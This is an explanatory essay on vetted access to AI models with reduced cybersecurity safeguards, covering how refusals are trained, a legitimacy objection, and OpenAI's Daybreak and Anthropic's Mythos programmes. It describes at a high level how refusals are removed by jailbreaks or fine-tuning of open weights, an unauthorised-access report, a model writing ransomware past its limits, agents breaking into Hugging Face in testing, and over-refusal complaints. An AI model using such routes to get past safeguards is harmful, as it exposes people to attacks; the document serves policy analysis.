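# Vetted access and secret keys for lifting AI model safeguards

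## The objection to locked safeguards and the proposal to unlock them for some

Vetted access to an AI model lets approved people or organisations use a version with some safeguards lifted, while the general public uses the restricted version. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from helping with a request. Vetted access is usually a company programme in which applicants show who they are and what they want the model for, and the company lifts some restrictions for those it accepts. Another method, keyed unlocking, is technical and uses a secret key to switch a model from its restricted to its less restricted behaviour.

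The practical case for vetted access is that much advanced knowledge is dual-use. An explanation of a software flaw can help an engineer repair it or a thief exploit it, so a developer that treats all users alike must either refuse the engineer or help the thief. Vetted access has also become a reply to the political complaint that a few companies decide for everyone what widely used models will refuse, and that some developers want to make those decisions very hard to reverse. How well it answers that complaint depends on who does the vetting and what happens to people who fail it or never apply.

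### How a model comes to refuse

A language model trained only on a large body of text will continue almost any text it receives. Refusals come mostly from what developers do after this training. In *Position*, a paper on how governments and companies could turn safety methods into tools of censorship, Ball and Hackemann (2026) divide the developer's means of control into three stages.

At the first stage, the developer chooses the training text and can leave out material on a subject so that the model never learns it. At the second stage, the developer trains the model further on how to answer. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare possible answers and the developer trains a second model to predict which ones they prefer. The main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer a polite refusal over bomb-making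 instructions, the main model learns to refuse. Other methods start from written rules. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", a model criticises and revises answers against a list of principles, and in OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", the model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers.

At the third stage, when the model is already in use, developers put hidden instructions in front of the user's message. Many also add classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block or reroute those they flag. Anthropic described an example when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the user sees a notice and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers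 instead, so the safeguard takes effect without Fable 5 itself refusing anything. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Around all this sit account rules. Developers publish usage policies, monitor traffic and close the accounts of people who break the terms.

Some restrictions on AI models are firmer than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sorts instructions into levels of authority. Rules at the "root" level are fixed for everyone, and most of them are prohibitions. Only OpenAI can vary the rules at the "system" level, for instance according to the user's age. Below these come instructions from businesses that build on OpenAI's models, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines that give way to context. A model asked to play a realistic pirate will therefore swear without being told to, but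 it will refuse to help with a bomb however the request is worded. Anthropic's constitution for Claude draws a similar line, setting "hard constraints" on a few high-stakes behaviours and leaving most of the rest to the model's judgment. The dispute over legitimacy concerns the rules that no user can override.

### Who can remove a refusal

A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can therefore change its safeguards at any time, for one customer or for all. It can also undo a faulty update. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, recall that OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Users sometimes get past a hosted model's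 refusals with cleverly written prompts, known as jailbreaks, but the developer can watch for these and respond.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and run it on their own machines. The user can leave out the classifiers. Removing the trained refusals takes only a little more work. The user fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small set of extra examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a few harmful examples can be enough and that the model can generate them itself. Users who lack the skill to do this can download a version from which a more capable team has already removed the refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands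 of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote, and OpenAI cannot recall or change those copies.

Vetted access to an open-weight model makes sense only if people without approval cannot give themselves the same access in a weekend. A tamper-resistant safeguard is designed to survive attempts by anyone who holds the model's weights to train it out. Developers want such safeguards because, as Tse and colleagues point out, safety training is the one protection that still applies after release, so the remaining risk depends largely on how long that training lasts. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode refusals without anyone intending it. A safeguard that survived both would let a developer publish a capable model for researchers, for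 hospitals that must keep data on their own premises and for speakers of languages that the large companies neglect, without also making its most dangerous uses available.

Some methods train the model against simulated tampering. Others filter the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, removed material related to biological threats from the data used to train a set of models. A user can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make doing so hard enough.

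Whether a key can unlock an ability depends on how the safeguard was made. A key can lift a refusal trained into a model that already has the ability, but it can't provide knowledge the model never learned. In that case, an approved laboratory would need a different model or would have to supply the missing knowledge itself.

### The legitimacy objection

If tamper resistance worked, a company could settle what a model refuses and publish that decision in a form that nobody, perhaps not even the company, could easily reverse. Critics object to this on grounds of legitimacy, which a model can lack even when it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the objectives someone has set for it. Legitimacy concerns what right they have to set and enforce those objectives, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) frames the test as whether the people who live under the system accept that authority as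 justified.

The critics tend to make the objection in pieces. Assembled, it runs as follows:

1. What a model refuses depends partly on value judgments about which reasonable people disagree.
2. The refusals of a widely used model restrict a great many people, and those people cannot override them.
3. Whoever restricts so many people on disputed matters needs a right to do so that those people have reason to accept: a mandate, a say in the rules, or at least a way to contest them.
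4. Developers set the restrictions themselves, with no mandate from the people affected and no effective say or appeal for them.
5. A tamper-resistant safeguard makes the restrictions hard to undo, even on a copy of the model that the user holds.
6. Developers therefore have no rightful authority to fix, for everyone and in a form that is hard to undo, what models will refuse.

OpenAI largely accepts premise 1. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it writes that what counts as "helpful and safe" comes from "inherently value-laden decision-making", which greater intelligence in the model will not settle. The premise is strongest in politics. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), developers decide which view a model takes when preferences conflict, and when it refuses or hedges, but their public statements reveal those decisions only in part, so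 outsiders have to infer them from the model's behaviour. The premise looks much weaker for nerve agents, where hardly anyone wants the model to help. But somebody still has to decide what to block, and what they block includes ordinary work. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that its classifiers were stricter than ideal and that most questions about biology and chemistry would go to the weaker model, which someone could object to while fully agreeing that models shouldn't help with bioweapons.

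Competition weakens premise 2. A user refused by one model can try another, and Ball and Hackemann recommend multiple competing models for this reason. But they also describe a few powerful companies as increasingly dominating the market. If those companies all refuse the same requests, switching between their models does not help.

A developer might reject premise 3 by arguing that a shop doesn't govern anyone when it declines to sell something. Political philosophers have developed theories of when private power needs public justification, and the answer probably depends on how easily people can do without the product. The comparison with a shop is least convincing for tamper-resistant open weights, because the company has handed over the weights but still restricts what the owner does with them.

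The evidence for premise 4 is fairly good, with one qualification. Anyone inside OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company gives final approval. OpenAI also collects public comments and reports that many changes came from them. This consultation is worth something, but the company remains free to ignore it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's constitution leaves open who is in charge of amending it and who must approve an amendment. He thinks it is far too early to make amendment difficult. Contributors to Lawfare, a law and security publication, are harsher. They think Anthropic's presentation overstates the document's legitimacy and is not clear enough about where the power to shape the model's behaviour lies.

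Premise 4 does not mean that a government order would solve the problem. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, and Ball and Hackemann report that about half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Those refusals have the state's authority behind them, but few critics of company power would call that an improvement.

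Premise 5 is still more an ambition than a fact, because patient fine-tuning can undo many safeguards. Without it, the objection applies in a milder form. Users of a hosted model can't remove its safeguards either, but the developer can revise them quickly if enough people complain. If tamper resistance on open weights succeeds, it will prevent users from removing the safeguards and the developer from revising them.

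None of this shows that the safeguards are bad. Ball and Hackemann call alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm. Someone could accept all six steps and still think it reckless to publish a capable model without safeguards against its worst uses. A middle course is attractive to people who hold both views.

### The reply, and where it came from

The middle course keeps the lock for the public and lets approved parties lift it. An approved vaccine laboratory, security firm or public body is no longer bound by the company's general rule, so the company has not fixed that rule for everyone, and those parties can easily undo it. This addresses the phrases "for everyone" and "hard to undo" in the conclusion, but not the company's lack of a mandate. It also creates a gatekeeping power, the power to decide who gets the reduced-safeguard version, on what terms and for how long. If the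 company keeps that power, it has more discretion than before, because it sets both the rule and the exceptions. If a ministry or a group of independent key-holders has it, the objection applies to them instead, and their claim to it may be no better than the company's.

The proposal to unlock safeguards for some users comes from the idea of structured access, and Shevlane (2022), *Structured Access*, is the standard statement of that idea. At the time, developers mostly argued over whether to publish a model or withhold it, and Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, thought these were poor options. Know-how of this kind has no "sweet spot" at which people know enough to do good with it but too little to do harm. But a developer can let people use a model without giving them the file, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building.

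Doing so takes two sorts of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are part of the software, while others are procedures. For example, a developer worried about medical diagnosis could remove medicine from the training data, or keep it and turn away people who want to use the system for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by altering the model or building their own. Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which users could reach only with approval and only through OpenAI's servers. The company sorted uses into those it generally considered safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case.

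He thought local copies were hard to control because the developer can't monitor their use or easily revoke access. However, he listed several techniques for them, including training a model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key. This protects the whole model from unlicensed use, while keyed unlocking applies a similar idea only to the safeguards.

In 2022 vetting controlled access to the model itself, but as of November 2026 the public can use the model and vetting controls who can use it with safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with one underlying model: Fable for all users, and Mythos for organisations that apply and work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Vetting can also be a stage before open release. Tse and colleagues recount that Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3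 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations.

Shevlane anticipated the legitimacy objection. He called it an obvious criticism that structured access "centralizes power in the hands of AI developers", who have products to sell, answer to nobody and might decide badly. He answered that governments or independent civil society bodies, rather than developers, could set standards for which capabilities should be available to whom. He also doubted that giving the technology away would spread power. Borrowing a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he argued that a person who gets unrestricted use of a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anyone else uses it. In his view, only a wider framework of governance could distribute that power.

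The answer is sound, but it depends on institutions that he described as possibilities, and the first studies of access in practice did not find them. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) took up his idea as a way to let academics examine industry models, but warned that such programmes might entrench existing inequalities among researchers. Later that year, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. The developers controlled access to their own programmes and could favour research that suited their priorities or posed little commercial threat, and few had an adequate appeals process. Harrington and Vermeulen proposed that policymakers create an access scheme with an independent mediator. Their study covered outside research in general, and programmes have multiplied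 since, so the findings are a reason to check the newer arrangements but do not prove how they work.

### An exception leaves the default where it was

Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom and a power also applies to vetted access, which can free one party from the default but can't change the default for everyone. The default here means whatever a member of the public without special approval gets from the model. (OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, for behaviour that users can override.)

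Fable 5 provides an example of both. When Anthropic launched the model, it announced a programme that would give a small number of life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. This is an exception, because a scientist in the programme gets full answers while a biology teacher who asks the same question still gets the weaker model. Anthropic also said that it hoped to narrow those safeguards as soon as possible. That would change the default, and the teacher would benefit without applying. In both cases the company decides, and admitting more scientists to the programme would not give the teacher, or anyone who speaks for the teacher, a say in what the safeguards block.

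An access arrangement can therefore be generous and leave the objection standing, or be stingy and go some way towards meeting it. Six questions help to tell which:

1. Who writes the criteria for approval? Whoever decides that a university post counts and ten years of independent work does not has settled many cases before anyone applies.
2. Who decides on each application? A public body may write the criteria and a company apply them, or the reverse.
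3. Does a rejected applicant get reasons, and can they appeal to someone other than the person who turned them down?
4. Who can revoke access, how fast, and on what grounds? Approval that a company or a government can withdraw overnight is a weak basis for a research programme or a business.
5. Who is shut out, whether by an explicit rule (nationality, for instance) or because they lack the employer, the money or the paperwork that the process takes for granted?
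6. Can anyone outside the developer change the default itself, for the people who will never apply?

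## OpenAI's Daybreak: identity checks for cybersecurity users

OpenAI's Daybreak programme lets approved people and organisations use its models for security work that its standard safeguards block. Both individuals and companies can apply, and for individuals much of the process is proving who they are. Daybreak is therefore a good test of whether standard checks, open to almost anyone, can remove some of a company's discretion in deciding who gets access.

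### From one programme to two tiers

OpenAI started the programme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work alone for hours or days. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to stop attackers had also hindered legitimate security work, so the company decided to look at the user as well as the request. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

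In April OpenAI announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, which it would automate over time. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Anthropic was then giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber at first, offering it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

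GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) shows how responses varied with the user's level of access, using a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user but offered to help detect the flaw. It wrote the exploit for an approved user, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. It refused even the approved user's request to run the exploit against a live website, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it. OpenAI said that the Cyber model was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the extra vetting mostly gave users permission to do more with similar capabilities.

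On 10 August OpenAI split the programme, by then part of its Daybreak product range, into two tiers, which it described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removed the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but kept the refusals trained into those models. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to refuse less and to perform better at certain tasks, such as finding unknown flaws and combining several exploits into one attack.

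OpenAI tested these versions on requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its standard safeguards and 2% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. OpenAI designed the test and filled it with requests that models tend to refuse, so the 2% doesn't show how useful Blue is for reviewing code or analysing malware. For advanced work, the model's refusals are the main barrier, and only Red gets a user past them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Mac program that avoids the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved in Chrome. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A thief could use such a program to take over someone's accounts, so safety at this level depends heavily on how well users are vetted.

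As its models improved, OpenAI added further restrictions on their most advanced cyber capabilities. In September it said that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on its risk scale, and that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, also went to a small number of approved customers. The concern was that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026).

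### What each tier unlocks

At the end of November 2026 OpenAI applied these rules:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Reduced refusals |
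| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing approved customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

When Blue began in August, it covered GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. By the end of November, an individual with Blue met the same refusals as the general public on Astra and on every GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 model in the table. The approval became less useful with each new release, without OpenAI having to revoke it. OpenAI said in mid-November that it was working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, and it may do the same for the later models.

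Under the exception in the second row, an employer's approval counts as a credential for its employees. A security analyst with Blue can get reduced refusals on Astra if their company has Red, but a freelancer with Blue cannot.

Neither tier removes all safeguards. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. In May OpenAI said its safeguards still blocked approved users from stealing credentials, hiding an intrusion, keeping a foothold in someone's system, deploying malware or exploiting third parties' systems. Even with Red, classifiers can still stop a request that looks dangerous or ambiguous, or send it to another model.

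### How an individual applies

Under its current rules, OpenAI will approve a freelance researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software only if she is at least 18 and lives in a region where Daybreak is offered, whatever her record. She also needs an eligible paid plan.

Then she has to secure her account. OpenAI requires individuals to turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two strong ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that can't be copied off it. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager is not enough. During registration, OpenAI also checks the key's model using proof supplied by the key, and it doesn't accept every certified key. The requirements are this strict because anyone who stole an approved account would get the reduced-safeguard version without having passed any check.

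She can start the identity check only after these steps. OpenAI then reviews the application, considering her identity and other signs of trust, the risks, what she wants to do, and her "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Age and a security key are the kind of objective criteria that OpenAI promised in April. But OpenAI must also judge how much good an applicant will do, and two honest reviewers could easily disagree about that.

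If OpenAI approves her, she gets Blue, but reduced refusals are off by default. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, she switches them on before making a request. If she uses a program that calls the models through OpenAI's programming interface, they have to be turned on in the program's settings. This limits accidents, since she can do ordinary work with the standard safeguards in place.

An applicant whose identity check fails may get another attempt, which may also fail. OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result, grant access themselves or tell her what the checks found. She can also lose an approval later if she lets her paid plan lapse or removes her security key. Fixing either problem does not automatically restore her access, because she has to apply again and OpenAI may turn her down.

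### How an organisation gets further

In August OpenAI said that approved individuals and organisations could have access to either tier. By the end of November it accepted applications for Red, the tier that covers advanced research, only from businesses, though it said that some individuals might have access as an exception. A freelancer therefore cannot apply for Red, even if she is as skilled as anyone on a corporate security team.

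At a company, any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the company, its security capabilities and its planned work. It can verify the company as a whole instead of checking each employee's identity. Once OpenAI approves the application, the company's administrators choose which staff or projects may use Daybreak.

Red makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval and a stricter setup, in which API requests must come from network addresses that OpenAI has agreed to in advance. OpenAI says a large contract does not guarantee any of this access. But business customers usually have an OpenAI account team that can find out what has gone wrong, while the freelancer has to use the general support desk.

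OpenAI gives some companies a further advantage through a partner programme, launched in June, for vetted cybersecurity companies that want to use its models to protect their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). By August Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks could build the models into their own products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. A small rival outside the programme can't offer its customers the same thing. Axios linked the second report to another headed "Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers", which is hard to reconcile with Matin's remark in April.

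OpenAI has also tried to widen access. In September it committed a billion dollars to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Later that month it offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine to help protect civilian infrastructure. Hospitals and water companies could gain a great deal from such help. The subsidy is generous, but it doesn't reduce OpenAI's power, because the company still decides who receives it.

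### The accounts that lost access in August

On 19 August 2026, nine days after the new tiers began, Blue users started reporting on OpenAI's community forum that they had lost access. Their reports are in two threads, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* and *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One user had passed the identity check on 11 August and was using Blue for work. Several said they had received no warning and that the application page now prompted them to apply as if for the first time.

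A reply posted in OpenAI's name blamed a "technical issue" that had affected a limited set of users, and said OpenAI had emailed them instructions for verifying again. Those instructions did not work for a number of people. Some couldn't start the new check. Others completed it and were told they were ineligible, and the system blocked one person from trying again after three failures.

In the best-documented case, a user lost access after holding it for more than a month. Support confirmed that OpenAI was at fault and told the user to reapply, but the new check came back "ineligible". Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Because support cannot override verification decisions, a user whom OpenAI had already approved had nobody to turn to who could fix OpenAI's mistake. The rule might be reasonable for first applications.

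OpenAI later apologised on its help page, calling the episode "our error", and said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. That wording suggests the fault may have let through people who should have failed, in which case some of the later rejections were correct. OpenAI has not said this explicitly, and the rejected users could not find out. People who had problems are also more likely to post in forum threads, so the threads don't show how many others got their access back without trouble.

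### Open-weight models as a way round the check

Security researchers who get too many refusals can switch to open-weight models, which require no approval. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (July 2026), a French report, described researchers leaving restricted American models for open ones, some of them Chinese.

OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, during testing, and a Chinese model helped to stop the attack, according to the security news site teiss. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue responded that all defenders needed powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones", as Soni and Singh report. They add that Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2 were gaining users in Silicon Valley because they nearly matched the American ones at a lower price, so fewer refusals were not their only attraction.

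The complaint also comes from inside companies that OpenAI favours, including its partner Cisco. In *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco of Cisco's research group, Talos, described a "safety penalty" that slows down teams responding to an attack. He urged organisations to make sure that their defensive AI can keep pace with attackers who face no such limits. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reported that by September, refusals were pushing security vendors to combine several models and to host open-weight ones themselves. These reports suggest that users are moving to other models, but they are weaker evidence of how many have done so.

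Open-weight models weaken the legitimacy objection's premise that people cannot escape a company's refusals, at least for those with the skill and hardware to run a large model. They also weaken OpenAI's safety case for vetting, because a criminal who would fail the identity check can download the same model as a researcher. OpenAI expected this. In February it wrote that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and it presented trusted access as a way to get the best tools to defenders first. On that view, vetting gives defenders some extra time, and wrongly rejecting one of them does the most harm while OpenAI's models are still well ahead.

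Switching to another model is a poor substitute for an appeal, though. The rejected researcher may end up with a weaker tool and still not know why OpenAI rejected her. OpenAI also loses the ability to monitor what she does.

### Who holds the power

OpenAI writes the criteria for access and can change who may apply without any outside body's agreement. It stopped accepting applications for Red from individuals within four months of announcing that they could have it. OpenAI did consult national security and cybersecurity officials in federal and state government, as well as large companies, about its approach. In the foreword to its April 2026 cybersecurity action plan, its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, wrote that resilience would require "working through democratic institutions and processes".

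OpenAI also decides each application. Automated identity checks make this less arbitrary than inviting a few dozen organisations, because someone with no connections can apply and pass. This advantage applies mainly to Blue, however, and the more powerful the model, the more the decision depends on OpenAI's judgment of the organisation.

A rejected applicant gets no account of the checks and can't appeal to anyone independent. OpenAI has reason to keep the details from applicants, because attackers have already fooled models by posing as defenders, as Soni and Singh note, and a detailed explanation would help an impostor do better next time. But OpenAI could still show the details in confidence to an outside reviewer who could correct mistakes. After August, OpenAI had several cases that such a reviewer could have settled.

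OpenAI can revoke access immediately, either for misuse or for a change in the applicant's plan or security settings. Speed matters when an account has been stolen or is being used to attack a hospital. It matters much less for a lapsed subscription or a fault in OpenAI's own system, where giving users brief notice would add little risk.

The rules shut out minors, people in excluded regions and anyone who can't pay for a plan and a security key. They also shut independent researchers out of Red. People without an employer often maintain the small open-source projects that large companies depend on, so excluding them harms security as well as fairness.

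None of these users can change the default, though OpenAI does respond to approved customers. It says that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version approved organisations use, addressed complaints from researchers who had met persistent refusals from the previous model. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which a student learning security gets, still refused nearly every request in the same test.

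## Anthropic's Mythos models: what counts as proof of a trustworthy user

Anthropic publishes a detailed list of the evidence it accepts from people who want its models with fewer cybersecurity safeguards. A penetration-testing firm, which companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, can look up which accreditations count, how many of its staff may have access and how long a decision should take. The list also shows what Anthropic treats as a sign of trustworthiness, and a reasonable person could have decided several points differently.

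### One model with two sets of safeguards

Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity classifiers for the small group of defenders who got Mythos 5 and kept them for everyone else. When no classifier is triggered, the two products perform almost identically.

In the system card, the technical report that came with the models, Anthropic found that Fable 5 did about as well on cyber tasks as the older Opus 4.8, because classifiers route such requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored far higher than both. An approved user therefore gets Fable 5, the public model, with some of its filters off, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber separately to refuse less.

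The later versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, follow the same pattern. Mythos lifts only some safeguards, so the biology safeguards stay on for security users, and life scientists apply through a different programme. To admit another applicant, Anthropic only has to decide whether to trust them, because the ability is already in the model that the public uses.

### From chosen partners to open applications

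At first Anthropic chose the users itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, offered Mythos Preview, an earlier model with no public counterpart, to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic had found that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic wanted the owners of the most important software to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

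Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the restricted release, saying it prevented outside experts from checking Anthropic's claims about the model. Organisations that wanted to become partners spent the next two months lobbying the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had regularly used Mythos Preview without authorisation since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside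 vendor and that nothing indicated the activity had spread further, but it did not confirm the report at the time.

If the report is right, carefully selecting organisations was not enough. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, says that thousands of people at the 40 or so companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic's vetting of the companies did not establish whether every employee and contractor deserved the same trust.

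On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. The main test in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) is whether a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. How much an organisation has to protect is a sensible basis for rationing a scarce tool, but it isn't evidence that the staff will use the tool honestly. Anthropic also expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such capabilities, which is too many to pick by hand.

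Anthropic already took applications for reduced safeguards, but only on weaker models. Its Cyber Verification Program began in April alongside Claude Opus 4.7 and covered Opus and Sonnet models. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compared it to the know-your-customer rules that require banks to identify their customers, learn their normal activity and examine the riskier ones more closely. Anthropic approved him a few days after he applied. He then found that Opus 4.7 would write ransomware for him, although his approval excluded it. He thought the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". This was one user's experience of one early version, but it is a direct sign that approval switched off more safeguards than Anthropic intended.

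In August, Anthropic tried a way of sharing Mythos that needs much less vetting. Customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code, but they received only a list of flaws and suggested repairs and could not give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. Someone who only wants their own software repaired can therefore benefit from Mythos without proving much about themselves.

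For those who need direct access, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older programme on 6 October. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, by Anthropic's count. The hand-picked partners clearly made good use of the model, but the count doesn't show how many more flaws the organisations Anthropic left out would have found.

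### The three tiers

The new programme has one tier for defensive work, one for authorised attacks on ordinary systems and one for authorised attacks on systems whose failure could endanger many people. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies the division by noting that its public models block most cyber work in order to limit attackers. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the page of rules for applicants, gave these terms:

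| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits | The same for critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
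| Users | No default limit (an individual's approval covers only that person) | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor sign-in; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Sign-in that resists phishing; the same key rule; company accounts and devices; limits on outbound network traffic; background checks | All the Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
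| Evidence | Identity or business check and a description of the work | The same, plus accreditations, certificates or records of past work | Proof of authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

From 15 December, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant sign-in and will no longer allow long-lived access keys, the codes that let a customer's software call the model. Like Daybreak's security keys, these controls are meant to stop a thief from using approval granted to an honest person.

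Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the most permissive tier, with the US government. The rules don't specify what the government looks for or whether it can veto an applicant. To qualify, an electricity company has to show that it needs to stage attacks on the grid and that the middle tier is too restrictive for the job, not just that it runs a grid. Anthropic made an exception for the members of Glasswing, moving them into Specialized Access without a new approval for current models, so it chose the tier's first organisations before it had published these criteria.

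Some requests are off limits in every tier, including those for mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion or election interference, and any for which the user states a malicious purpose. Approval lifts only cyber safeguards, and approved users may still run into blocks on legitimate work. At first, approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that wants to use Claude for its clients has to apply again for each service it sells.

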